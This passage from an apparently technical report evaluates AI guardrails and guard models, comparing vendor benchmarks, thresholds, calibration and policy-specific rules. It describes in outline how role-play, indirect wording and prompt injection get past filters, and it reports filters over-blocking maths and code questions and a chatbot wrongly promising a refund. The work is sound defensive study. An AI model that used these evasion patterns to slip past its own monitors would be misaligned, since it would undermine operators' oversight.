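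Google's documentation can mislead readers about the default settings. Google Cloud correctly describes the filters as off by default for current models, but further down the same page, the instructions for one way of calling the API still label "medium and above" as the default. According to the page, thresholds in the web console apply only to the probability that a text is harmful, while the API by default also considers how severe the harm would be. An operator who tests a threshold in the console may therefore find that the same threshold blocks more through the API.

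A default can also change after an operator has accepted it. Model Armor templates that follow Google's "Stable" version moved to v3 in most regions in September 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Google will retire v1 and v2 on December 17. Google says v3 detects jailbreaks better and produces far fewer false blocks. Even if it does, an operator who tested a threshold in the spring has to test it again, because the threshold now applies to different scores. The Gemini API avoids this problem because Google doesn't change its adjustable filters for models it has already released.

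### Wavestone's test of nine guardrails

In 2025 the consulting firm Wavestone compared nine guardrails without customising any of them. Its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* covers products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the commercial product Lakera Guard, and five open-source tools. Wavestone sent each guardrail prompts from a public collection. A third of the prompts were malicious, and some were deliberately ambiguous.

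All three cloud guardrails had F1 scores above 80%. That is a good result, but a guardrail that blocked every prompt would still score 50% on this test, because it would catch every malicious prompt and a third of its blocks would be correct.

An F1 of 80% also doesn't show how many errors were missed malicious prompts and how many were blocked legitimate ones. Microsoft's filter blocked no legitimate prompts in this test, so it could have reached 80% while missing a third of the malicious ones. Wavestone suggests Microsoft's filter where convenience matters most and Amazon's, which caught the most malicious prompts, for critical uses.

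Two of the open-source tools, Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails, marked every prompt as malicious, and a third, LLM Guard, marked none. These results probably reflect missing configuration more than poor detection. Developers use such tools to build their own guardrails, and Wavestone recommends NeMo Guardrails to companies that need advanced customisation. These products barely work as guardrails until they are tuned, so the benefit of configuring them could be very large.

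Wavestone then tested the three cloud guardrails with Promptfoo, a program that automatically sends prompts based on many known attack techniques. The prompts were meant to produce harmful content or expose private data, and each guardrail blocked between 95% and 97% of them. Because every prompt was malicious, the test could not measure a false block rate, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

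Google's and Amazon's guardrails have adjustable sensitivity, so Wavestone repeated the attacks at each level. Stricter levels caught more malicious prompts but also blocked more legitimate ones. Even the loosest level stopped most attacks, but some got through at the strictest. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found malicious prompts getting through at the strictest settings. Microsoft's guardrail stopped the most serious attacks but let more through overall than Google's or Amazon's did at their loosest level.

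An operator can expect only a small gain from changing the threshold alone. When a filter's default setting already blocks 95% of a set of attacks, tightening the threshold can block at most the remaining 5%, and in these results it did not block all of those. A stricter threshold burdens every legitimate user but stops only a few more of every hundred malicious prompts.

Wavestone found that some attacks get through even at the highest sensitivity, and concludes that it is important to customise guardrails for the use case. Its tests do not support that conclusion, because Wavestone did not try any custom rules and lists the effect of custom configurations as future work. Whether a rule would help depends on what the attacker wants. A rule that limits the insurer's assistant to insurance would probably stop a request for weapon instructions, but it would be less useful against someone trying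 to extract another customer's policy details.

Vendors give similar advice, also without measurements of how much each change is likely to help. Microsoft tells customers who find too many misses or false blocks to try other severity thresholds, add lists of blocked terms, and build custom categories if the standard ones don't fit their policy. This order is sensible because changing thresholds takes the least effort.

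### ML6's test in Dutch

The same three cloud products did much worse in a second benchmark. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) reports the test, which the consulting firm ML6 published in June. ML6 assembled about 80,000 prompts in Dutch, drawing on its own experience of attacking AI systems and on realistic conversations with companies' assistants. Of these prompts, 37% were harmful, and most of the harmful ones tried to override the assistant's instructions or get around its policies. ML6 sent the prompts to four guardrails at "default or near-default" settings.

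The last column below converts each precision figure to a service where 1% of prompts are malicious, assuming the error rates stay the same.

| Guardrail | Miss rate | False block rate | Precision in the test | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 67.3% | 6.9% | 73.7% | 4.6% |
| Microsoft Content Safety and Prompt Shield | 36.2% | 10.9% | 77.6% | 5.6% |
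| Cisco AI Defense | 15.7% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 8.7% |
| Google Model Armor | 15.4% | 15.5% | 76.3% | 5.2% |

In the test, at least seven in ten of the prompts each product blocked were harmful, but that share would fall below one in ten if only 1% of all prompts were harmful. Cisco's guardrail would then block about 10 legitimate prompts for each harmful one it caught, and Amazon's would block 21. On a service with 100,000 prompts a day, Amazon's guardrail would miss 673 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and block about 6,800 legitimate ones, while Google's would miss 154 and block more than 15,000.

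These figures probably overstate the problem of false blocks for an ordinary customer service. ML6 deliberately included ambiguous messages in its test, while most people who write to an insurer ask when a premium is due or how to report a broken window, and a filter should block far fewer of those messages. If an operator's false block rate were a tenth of Cisco's, with the same recall, its precision at a 1% base rate would be 49% instead of 8.7%. The test's legitimate prompts are harder than those in real use, which lowers precision, but its share of harmful prompts is also higher, which raises it.

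Sendín describes Amazon's guardrail as conservative, meaning that it misses more harmful prompts so that it blocks fewer legitimate ones. That trade-off explains only part of its lower catch rate. If an operator used Cisco's guardrail but let through a random 22% of the prompts it flagged, the false block rate would fall to about 6.9%, the same as Amazon's. The guardrail would still catch about 65% of the harmful prompts, twice Amazon's share.

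The two products therefore lie on different trade-off curves for these prompts. An operator using Amazon's guardrail would have had more reason to look for a better detector, perhaps Amazon's newer tier, than to lower the threshold.

Cisco's and Google's guardrails missed nearly the same share of malicious prompts, but Google's blocked far more legitimate ones. If 1% of 100,000 prompts were malicious, Google's guardrail would catch about three more of them than Cisco's and wrongly block about 6,500 more legitimate prompts. Google's default looks too strict for these prompts. A looser threshold might have caught nearly as many malicious prompts, but ML6 tested only one setting for each product, so its results don't show how the products would perform at other settings.

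Cisco's first place warrants some caution because Sendín's biography mentions industry collaborations through several organisations, including Cisco. This does not show that the test was biased, and nothing in the reported method obviously favours Cisco. But ML6 chose the prompts, decided which were harmful and configured the products, and each of these decisions can change a ranking. Default miss rates vary several-fold even without Cisco, since the other three products range from 15% to 67%.

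### How much of the difference is language

Language support may explain Amazon's result. AWS warns in *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that guardrails are "ineffective" in languages the product does not support. The Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier supports Dutch, and AWS has tuned its models specifically for it.

Sendín does not say which tier ML6 used. If it was Classic, the default, the 67.3% miss rate is unsurprising, because that filter was not built for Dutch. The figure would then be a fair measure of what a Dutch company gets if it never looks at the tier setting, but not of what Amazon's product can do in Dutch. The operator could easily reduce misses by moving to the Standard tier, without writing any rules.

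AWS's own figures suggest that its Standard tier could catch far more harmful prompts with fewer false blocks. Across 14 common languages, the company reports recall above 78% and balanced accuracy above 88%, which together imply a false block rate of around 2%. In its test, ML6 measured 32.7% recall and a 6.9% false block rate. However, the two tests used different prompts, and vendors have an incentive to test on material that suits their products. Even in AWS's test, the Standard tier may have missed up to 22% of harmful texts.

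Microsoft and Google don't list Dutch as a tested language either. Microsoft trained and tested its main harm filters in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. Google's list, from June 2025, has nine, and operators have to enable multi-language detection themselves. Yet Google's guardrail had the lowest miss rate of the four. A language's absence from a vendor's list is a reason to test the guardrail in that language, but it does not predict how many harmful prompts will get through.

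The products may have differed partly because of how they handle non-English text. Google mentioned a translation step for non-English requests in its March 2026 release notes. A guardrail that first translates a Dutch prompt into English can use what its classifier learned from English examples, as long as the translation preserves the meaning. This is only a possible explanation, because Google does not describe the step in detail and ML6 did not examine why the products differed.

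Language also affects false blocks. Sendín gives the example of the Dutch word "hoe", which means "how" but can trigger a filter that treats it as English slang. This would be a serious defect for a Dutch insurer, because customers begin many questions with that word. Raising the threshold to fix it would also let through real insults with the same score, so the insurer would need a filter that recognises Dutch or an exception for the word.

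An operator that serves several languages can therefore have a different miss rate for each language under the same setting. Suppose 90% of an insurer's malicious prompts are in English, where its filter misses 5%, and 10% are in Dutch, where it misses 67%. The overall miss rate is 11.2%, and Dutch prompts account for 60% of the malicious prompts that get through. Lowering the threshold for everyone would block more legitimate English prompts to fix a problem that mostly concerns Dutch ones. The insurer would need separate miss rates for each language to see this.

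### Other reasons the two tests disagree

Language cannot explain the whole gap, part of which comes from comparing different kinds of figures. Wavestone's 95–97% is the share of automated attacks blocked, whereas ML6's recall covers a mixture of attacks, policy violations and unclear requests. Wavestone's first test is a closer match because it mixed malicious and legitimate prompts. The malicious share was similar in both, at 33% and 37%, so the F1 scores are roughly comparable.

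On that measure, Google's guardrail performed about equally well in both tests, with an F1 above 80% in Wavestone's and 80.2% in ML6's. Microsoft's scored above 80% in Wavestone's test but 70% in ML6's. Amazon's fell to 45.3% in ML6's test, which is consistent with its default tier working in an unsupported language. Wavestone does not state the language of its prompts, but they were probably mostly in English, because they came from a public collection and, as Sendín notes, most public benchmarks are almost entirely in English.

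The types of attack also differed. Promptfoo draws on known techniques, which vendors can train their filters to recognise. ML6 found that most products handled explicit attacks reasonably well. The hard cases depended on context, such as indirect requests, specialised vocabulary, or customers who swear because they have just had an accident.

The two firms probably also disagree about what counts as malicious. Wavestone's automated attacks sought harmful content or private data, which most vendors set out to block. ML6 included attempts to get around a company's policies, and whether such a prompt is a violation can depend on a policy the guardrail was never given. Sendín gives the example of an insurance customer who writes that a dog has broken its leg. The customer may want to know whether the pet insurance covers it, or may want veterinary advice that the insurer does not wish to give.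 The right response depends on the insurer's rules, so no general threshold can determine it.

Some of the misses in ML6's benchmark are failures to recognise an attack, which a better detector could reduce. Others may be requests that the default configuration had no instruction to stop, and the operator would need a use-specific rule to block them. Sendín does not report how many misses fall into each group, so nobody can calculate from the benchmark how many customisation would have prevented.

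The products also ranked differently in the two tests. Amazon's guardrail caught more malicious prompts than any other product in Wavestone's first test, but fewer than any other in ML6's. Microsoft's blocked no legitimate prompts in Wavestone's first test and 10.9% of them in ML6's. A company that chose Amazon's product because of Wavestone's results, then launched in the Netherlands with the default tier, could have had the weakest protection of the four products ML6 tested.

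Both sets of results also go out of date quickly. Google released v3 of its Model Armor filters less than a month before ML6 published, and by September had made v3 the stable version and introduced v4. Google also upgraded the filters for general harmful content in July. The 15.4% miss rate and the 15.5% false block rate may therefore no longer apply to the version new customers get.

The most useful figure for an operator is its own miss rate on prompts like those its service receives. AWS recommends a labelled set of safe, harmful and borderline examples that covers every language the application serves. Even a fairly small set can reveal a serious problem. If 30 of 200 harmful prompts get through, the true miss rate for prompts of that kind is probably between about 11% and 21%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a guardrail like Google's in the Dutch test from one like Amazon's,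 but far too wide to choose between Google's and Cisco's.

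## What stricter thresholds and more categories change

In tests on fixed prompt sets, stricter thresholds sometimes stop many of the malicious prompts that a guardrail had missed and sometimes almost none. The result depends mainly on how high the guardrail scored those prompts. Some score so close to zero that a threshold low enough to catch them would also block a large share of ordinary customers.

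### Three cloud platforms at their strictest settings

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tests three unnamed cloud platforms with every safety filter on and every threshold at its strictest level. Unit 42 sent them 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones from JailbreakBench, a public collection. All 123 had already worked as jailbreaks in earlier tests. Unit 42 finished testing before March 10, 2025, so the results describe older versions of these products.

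| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts the input filter blocked (of 123) | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Harmless prompts the input filter blocked (of 1,000) | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Missed prompts that led to a harmful answer | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The platforms' strictest settings performed differently. Even at its strictest, Platform 1 let nearly half of the malicious prompts through. Platform 3 caught only two more malicious prompts than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless ones. On a service where 1% of prompts are malicious, those rates imply about 760 extra false blocks for each extra malicious prompt that Platform 3 catches. The exact ratio means little because it rests on those two prompts, but Platform 3 clearly blocked many more harmless prompts for very little extra protection.

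The harm from false blocks depends on the application. Of Platform 3's 131 false blocks, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review computer code. An insurer's customers seldom ask for either, but a homework assistant with this filter would be nearly useless.

Most of the prompts that got through used role-play, and most of the rest were indirect requests. The counts for Platform 1 are inconsistent. Its filter reportedly blocked 65 of 123 prompts, which leaves 58 misses, but the breakdown of misses covers only 51. The miss rate was therefore either 47% or 41%, and Platform 1 ranks last either way.

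All three platforms ran the same language model, which refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts on its own. That left 14 for the guardrails to block, which is why so few of the prompts they missed led to harmful answers.

Unit 42 also ran the output filters alone. On Platforms 1, 2 and 3, they stopped 9, 13 and 8 of the 14 remaining harmful answers, and each blocked at most two replies to the 1,000 harmless prompts. On Platform 3, an operator who checked answers instead of prompts would have avoided all 131 false blocks but let six harmful answers through.

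A later test of Microsoft's filter supports this. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the filter at the medium threshold on 1,250 hand-labelled conversations. Checking only the answers gave users the most replies that were both safe and relevant, because the model handled many risky prompts safely by itself. Checking both prompts and answers let the fewest harmful replies through. An operator with too many false blocks can therefore check only answers instead of loosening the filter. However, users then wait longer for the first words of an answer, and the filter cannot undo an action the model has already taken through other software.

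Unit 42's parent company sells products for protecting AI systems, so it benefits when customers find the built-in guardrails inadequate. The study also tested only the strictest setting, so it shows how many harmful prompts still get through at that level, but not how many more are blocked than at a looser one.

### Blunt prompts and ambiguous ones

The Jev experiment does show the effect of tightening the threshold, because Cognetti and Krishnamachari recorded a score for every prompt. Their 720 malicious prompts came from AdvBench, a list of bluntly worded harmful instructions, and XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that use similar words.

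| Prompts | Average score | Blocked at 0.90 | Blocked at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520) | 0.98 | 510 | 517 |
| XSTest, unsafe (200) | 0.87 | 151 | 181 |
| XSTest, safe (250) | 0.14 | 1 | 24 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 catches seven more AdvBench prompts and 30 more unsafe XSTest questions, but it also blocks 23 more safe XSTest questions. The number of AdvBench prompts caught changes little because 98% of them already score above 0.90. An operator who tested only on AdvBench would conclude that the threshold barely matters, choose 0.90 to avoid blocking legitimate users, and miss a quarter of the unsafe XSTest questions.

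Nineteen unsafe XSTest questions still score below 0.50. One of them, about shooting a politician, scores 0.47, while "What is suicide?" scores 0.59, so no threshold on this score can block the first question and allow the second.

The next table counts what users received after the filter and the model's refusals. In the tiered versions, Jev also checks the model's answers to prompts with middling scores.

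| Configuration | Malicious prompts answered (of 720) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 | 3 |
| Input filter at 0.50 | 17 | 27 |
| Tiered, 0.30 and 0.90 | 40 | 10 |
| Input filter at 0.765 | 33 | 10 |
| Tiered, retuned | 28 | 10 |

The first tiered version refuses fewer prompts than the filter at 0.50, mostly because of its looser threshold, not the second check. A single input filter at 0.765 refuses the same number of safe prompts, and the model answers seven fewer malicious ones. After retuning, the tiered version is ahead by five prompts.

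Lowering the single filter's threshold from 0.765 to 0.50 prevents 16 harmful answers and adds 17 refusals. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common malicious prompts are. If 1% of prompts were malicious and all legitimate prompts were as easy to mistake for harmful ones as XSTest's, the operator would refuse about 300 legitimate prompts for each harmful answer prevented. An insurer's ordinary customers should see far fewer refusals, though people asking about suicide clauses would be refused disproportionately often.

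### Thresholds tuned on the test set

Cognetti and Krishnamachari then searched in steps of 0.01 for the best combination of three thresholds, two for prompts and one for answers. The combination they found reduced the number of malicious prompts answered by the tiered version from 40 to 27 without increasing refusals. However, they chose the thresholds and measured the result on the same 970 prompts. A search like this fits the thresholds to chance details of those prompts, for example by placing one just above the score of a particular safe question. Scores on another set of prompts will differ slightly, so the improvement may be smaller there.

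To see how much of the gain would carry over to new prompts, the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the remaining 40%. They had set a limit of 10% on safe prompts refused, but the thresholds refused 14% in the test. The tiered design also lost its advantage, with both designs answering 2.8% of malicious prompts. The search had selected a tiered version that never used its second check.

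The overshoot may be due to chance, because the second group held only 100 safe prompts. A filter with a true refusal rate of 10% would refuse 14 or more of them about one time in eight. An operator with a test set this small could not tell an acceptable filter from one that refuses 50% more safe prompts than intended.

A larger set of legitimate prompts does not help if they differ from the ones the guardrail will see in use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which deals with jailbreak detectors, uses the term calibration transfer for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false block rate on other legitimate prompts. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on one collection of harmless prompts and got false alarm rates of 27% to 31% on XSTest's safe questions. Those detectors read a model's internal activity, but ordinary guardrails, which read text, have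 the same weakness.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether thresholds set on one collection of real chatbot conversations carry over to another. Thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts in WildChat, a public collection, flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% in another, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Raising the thresholds to get back to 1% let more harmful requests through. Of 344 harmful requests that the protected model was willing to answer, one guard, Qwen3Guard, missed 245 before the change and 330 after it. Both collections contain general chat, and questions about home and car insurance differ from general chat more than the two collections differ from each other. An insurer should therefore set its thresholds on messages from its own customers and check them on messages not used for tuning.

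### An automatic search over 48 configurations

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) used a program to try out settings, which is slow to do by hand. The system combined a small open model, Mistral-7B, with a classifier that filtered its answers and four optional safety instructions that told the model what to refuse. Pairing each of the 16 possible combinations of instructions with each of three filter modes gave 48 configurations. Each configuration received 50 requests for malicious code, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts.

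Jailbreaks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time without the filter and 88% to 94% of the time with it, regardless of the instructions. Taken at face value, this would mean that neither a filter nor any wording of the instructions makes much difference.

The same classifier filtered the answers and judged the results, so the design does not support that reading. In one mode, the filter substituted a stock refusal for every answer that scored 0.5 or more. The classifier then judged about 90% of the final jailbreak exchanges harmful. If it used the same cut-off for judging, those exchanges must have contained stock refusals, because the filter had already removed every answer that scored that high. The classifier would have marked them as harmful because it scores the malicious prompt together with the reply. The 90% may therefore be a poor measure of how often the jailbreaks worked.

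The names of the modes are also misleading. The "strict" mode blocks less than the "mild" mode, because it blocks at 0.8 rather than 0.5. Abdulkadir highlights a drop in malicious code from 48% to 38% in the strict mode with no safety instructions. In the same comparison, the rate fell only to 44% in the mild mode, even though that mode blocks more. Averaged over all the instructions, the success rates are in the expected order, at about 50% without a filter, 47% at the 0.8 cut-off and 44% at 0.5.

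Chance explains the odd result. In a test of 50 prompts, each prompt counts for two percentage points, and a configuration with a true success rate of 47% can score anywhere from about 33% to 61%. Malicious code results across the whole grid ranged from 38% to 60%, and choosing the lowest of 48 such numbers mostly selects the luckiest configuration.

The search program, Optuna, tried 24 configurations on 10 prompts from each set, then retested the best five on all 50 in each set. It found settings about as good as the best in the full grid while using roughly 1,500 prompts instead of 7,200. The same method could also save prompts in larger tests. But with only 10 prompts, a single answer changes the result by 10 percentage points, which makes the search less reliable. An operator who wants to automate tuning needs a separate judge, several hundred prompts of each kind, and a final test on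 prompts that weren't used in the search.

### Overconfident scores

An operator can calculate a threshold from how serious each type of error is only if the guard model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the prompts it scores at 0.9 are malicious.

Few guard models meet this standard. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). They grouped each model's verdicts by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts, and averaged the gaps to get a calibration error. The best model for prompts, WildGuard, had an average error of 14.4 percentage points. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard's F1 was 92.8% but its calibration error rose to 34.9 points,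 so a filter can classify prompts well and still give poor probabilities.

The usual repair is temperature scaling. It converts a score $p$ to log-odds, divides by a constant $T$, and converts the result back:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $T=4$, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.73, 0.02 becomes 0.27, and 0.5 does not change. The scores become less extreme but keep their order, so the operator can still choose from the same combinations of miss rate and false block rate.

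Hu (2026) confirmed this in *Safety-Flag* on six general-purpose language models acting as content filters. All six were overconfident, and the best values of $T$ ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Scaling cut their calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size without changing any decisions at the default cut-off. Calibration therefore helps an operator who wants to derive a threshold from costs, but not one who picks the threshold that gives an acceptable false block rate on a good sample of prompts.

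A filter's scores can also be so extreme that changing the threshold does little. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compared a new classifier with general-purpose models instructed to act as filters. At default settings, the classifier and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had nearly the same F1 on prompts, 88.8% and 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe prompts, the classifier caught 78.6% of harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. A model that reasons before giving a verdict tends to give scores close to certainty, even when it is wrong. The safe prompts it wrongly flags then score almost the same as the harmful ones, so raising the threshold enough to let them through also lets through much of the harmful content.

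Karne found an extreme case in gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open guardrail model. Its threshold had to be within a hundred-millionth of 1 to flag only 1% of harmless prompts. That close to 1, rounding errors determined some of the results, and between 17% and 25% of the requests switched between flagged and not flagged from one run to the next.

Adjusting the threshold helps much more when a guard's scores are more evenly spread, although the usual threshold can be a poor choice for such guards. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 reached their best F1 at a threshold near 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5, so an operator who kept 0.5 would miss many harmful prompts that the lower threshold would catch. Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model, gave nearly the same results at every threshold.

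Customers of cloud services may not be able to check which kind of guard they have. *Poly-Guard* (2025) left out all score-based measures because services such as Microsoft's and Amazon's do not expose confidence values. Their customers can count the harmful prompts missed at each setting but cannot see how close each prompt came to being caught.

### More categories, and a threshold for each

Lowering a filter's threshold is an indirect way to catch a kind of harm it was not built to detect. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm. In Hu's tests, it missed 50.2% of harmful items, including most of those from BeaverTails, a benchmark that sorts harm into 14 categories. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. Both flagged fewer harmless items than the average general-purpose model, which flagged a third of them.

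Any false blocks that extra categories add count toward the operator's limit. Iris Content Guard gives every prompt 14 scores, and in the test with the 5% limit it flagged a prompt if any score crossed the threshold. If no safe prompt were flagged in more than one category, each category could flag only about 0.36% of safe prompts on average. Overlap allows somewhat more, but an operator who needs only three categories can switch off the other eleven and make each of the three stricter within the same limit.

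With the shared threshold, the classifier also caught a much larger share of harmful prompts in some categories than in others. It caught 78.6% of all harmful prompts but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons, which most operators would least want to miss. Separate thresholds would correct this, and an insurer could set a very low one for chemical weapons while blocking almost no legitimate prompts.

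Ovalle and colleagues recommend thresholds for individual categories but did not measure how much those thresholds help. They work for Reflection, which developed the classifier, and they used Reflection's benchmark both to set the thresholds and to report the results. The 61.1% is therefore more useful as evidence that categories differ than as a forecast for any particular service. Unit 42 did not measure the effect of individual thresholds either, because it switched on all the categories at once.

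Thresholds work less well when the operator wants to control how severe the content may be. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,000 prompts into five levels of severity and defined three policies. The strict policy allowed only harmless prompts, the moderate one also allowed the mildest harmful level, and the loose one allowed the two mildest harmful levels. They used 400 other examples to choose a separate threshold for each guard under each policy. Even so, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one.

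Most guards' scores measure confidence that a text is harmful rather than the severity of the harm, so an operator who raises the threshold to let mild texts through lets through texts with low-confidence scores instead.

Part of the drop, though, occurs because fewer prompts count as harmful under the loose policy. Half of the prompts were harmless and the rest were split equally among the four other levels, so 50% counted as harmful under the strict policy and 25% under the loose one. If a filter missed 20% of harmful prompts and blocked 10% of allowed ones under both policies, its F1 would fall from 84% to 76% for that reason alone. The remaining difference suggests that an operator with a tolerant policy should look for a guard that grades severity. Ding and colleagues trained one, FlexGuard, which scores severity from 0 to 100, and they report that its performance drops less when the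 policy changes.

### Misses within reach and out of reach

Karne's test of wording shows most clearly how far a lower threshold can go. A language model rewrote 647 harmful requests so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, and human annotators checked a sample to make sure the request itself had not changed. Gemma-4-31B, the model the guards are meant to protect, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version.

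The table shows how many of those 344 got past three guards, at thresholds that would flag a given share of ordinary chat prompts.

| Guard | 0.1% of ordinary prompts flagged | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 298 | 177 | 80 | 39 |
| Qwen3Guard | 344 | 245 | 103 | 85 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 321 | 294 | 272 |

WildGuard scored most of these requests as somewhat suspicious. Accepting a false-block rate of 10% instead of 1% stops another 138 of them, leaving 39. With Llama Guard 3, the same change stops only 49 more. Llama Guard 3 scores four in five of the requests below the highest-scoring tenth of everyday conversation, so an operator would have to block far more than 10% of legitimate prompts to stop them.

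On a service where 1% of prompts were malicious and all of those were like these, even WildGuard's improvement would add about 22 false blocks for each additional malicious request stopped. With Llama Guard 3, the figure would be 63.

These results also give less reason to rely on the model to refuse what the filters miss, as it mostly did in Unit 42's tests. At the 1% setting, the text guards that Karne tested were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch indirect requests that the model would refuse as those it would answer. Softer wording lowers the guard's score and also makes the model less likely to refuse, so the guard tends to miss the prompts that the operator most needs it to catch.

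Retraining the guard raised recall more than adjusting its threshold did. Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on harmful and harmless requests in all three styles and kept the 1% limit on ordinary prompts. Recall on new indirect requests that the model would answer rose from 24% to 89%. False blocks of XSTest's safe questions also rose, from 0.4% to 9.4%, because the extra training made the guard more likely to block questions with words such as "kill". A later version of the training halved that increase. The new requests came from the same rewriting process as the training examples, which probably inflates the recall figure, but no threshold on the original guard came near 89% recall at the same false block rate.

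Guards score some attacks as almost certainly harmless. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested several detectors on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text to redirect an application. At a threshold of 0.5, the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of the attacks. The missed attacks had an average score of 0.011. Temperature scaling raised that average to 0.287 but, as expected, caught none of them.

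Jev missed 65% of the injections, and the ones it missed had an average score of 0.163. At the same threshold, it had missed 3.1% of the AdvBench and XSTest prompts. The two teams asked Jev different questions, which may explain some of the difference, but the kind of attack matters as much as the setting. Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem, because Jev's false block rate was already 4.8%. Limiting that rate to 1% would have cut the share of attacks caught to 12.5%.

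Sending doubtful cases to a better judge did not make up for the weaker detectors either. Lan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the reviewer and found that it had to check more than 91.8% of inputs for the system to miss no more than 1% of attacks. The system then also blocked between 41% and 46% of legitimate inputs. These results are worse than they would be in ordinary use, because the reviewer used a threshold that blocked almost everything and 88% of the inputs were attacks, most of them from a single benchmark. The detectors' low scores for some attacks are more likely to persist as a problem, since a system that reviews only uncertain cases will miss an attack that the detector is confident is harmless.

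An operator whose guardrail reveals its scores can find out in an afternoon whether a stricter threshold would help, by comparing the scores of the malicious prompts it missed with those of legitimate messages. If the threats the insurer missed score between 0.3 and 0.45 for violence, and few customers' messages score that high, it can lower the violence threshold to 0.3 and catch those threats while blocking few customers. If requests for help with a false claim score 0.02 in every category, just like questions about when a premium is due, no threshold will separate the two, and the insurer has to make the guardrail check for something else, such as fraud.

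## What rules written for one application add

A rule written for one application can catch requests that no general category covers, such as requests for help with a false insurance claim. Guard models trained to read such rules apply them much better than ordinary filters do, but in recent tests they still missed roughly a fifth to two fifths of violations. None of those tests compared how many malicious prompts reached a real application before and after its operator added rules, so any figure for the reduction is an estimate.

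### What general categories leave out

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for a refund that its chatbot had wrongly offered. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, point out that refunds fall far outside the harm categories of filters such as Llama Guard. The chatbot's answer contained no violence, hatred or sexual content, so no threshold on those categories would have blocked it. The airline would have needed its own rule, such as one forbidding the chatbot to promise refunds.

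A customer asked the chatbot an ordinary question and got a wrong answer. A rule against promising refunds could have prevented the loss, but it would not have reduced the number of malicious prompts getting through, because nobody had attacked the chatbot.

Many application rules don't concern misuse. Hoover and colleagues' examples include refusing discounts, accepting returns only for orders from the last 60 days, and mentioning an industry award when a customer brings up reliability. Other rules do concern misuse, such as the insurer's rule against helping with false claims, or one that forbids a gym's assistant from telling anyone else a member's appointment times.

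### Five ways to add a rule

The simplest method, a list of blocked terms, ignores context. In one of Hoover and colleagues' test cases, the policy forbids discussing shell companies in tax havens. A customer looking for a birthday present hears about a shop called Cayman Shells, which sells seashells. A list containing "Cayman" and "shells" would block that conversation, although it breaks no rule.

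A banned topic, such as "advice on inventing or exaggerating damage", can catch wording that the operator did not foresee.

A written policy supplies a guard model with definitions, examples and exceptions each time the model checks a conversation. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to use such policies, and its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the online safety organisation ROOST, gives advice on writing them.

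Operators can also train a classifier on examples of what their application should allow and block, though this takes more work than writing rules. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers apply the same idea to a few extreme dangers, using far more resources.

The last method is to limit the assistant to its intended topics and block everything else.

### How DynaGuard learned to apply written rules

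DynaGuard is a guard model that reads a policy and a conversation and decides whether the assistant broke any of the policy's rules. Its developers, at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, needed many policies to train it, because a model that sees only a few can memorise them.

The researchers started by writing about 500 rules by hand, on subjects from tone of voice to data protection law. Language models expanded these to 5,000, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. A program then combined the rules, typically three or four at a time, and a language model reworded them, which produced 40,000 different policies. For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation in which the assistant either followed the rules or broke them, sometimes because the user tricked it.

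GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time because language models judge single rules most reliably. Training then required DynaGuard to check the whole policy at once. Three people reviewed 743 of the harder conversations and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations and shares no rules with the training data. The researchers chose 12 kinds of business harm and 16 ways a guard might fail, and described by hand how the assistant breaks or keeps a rule in each case. They used language models to help turn the descriptions into dialogue. The median policy in the test has ten rules, and the longest has 91.

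| Guard | F1 on general harm, average of six tests | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1% | 13.1% |
| WildGuard | 80.0% | 20.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 54.0% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9% | 70.1% |
| DynaGuard, 1.7 billion parameters | 79.5% | 65.2% |
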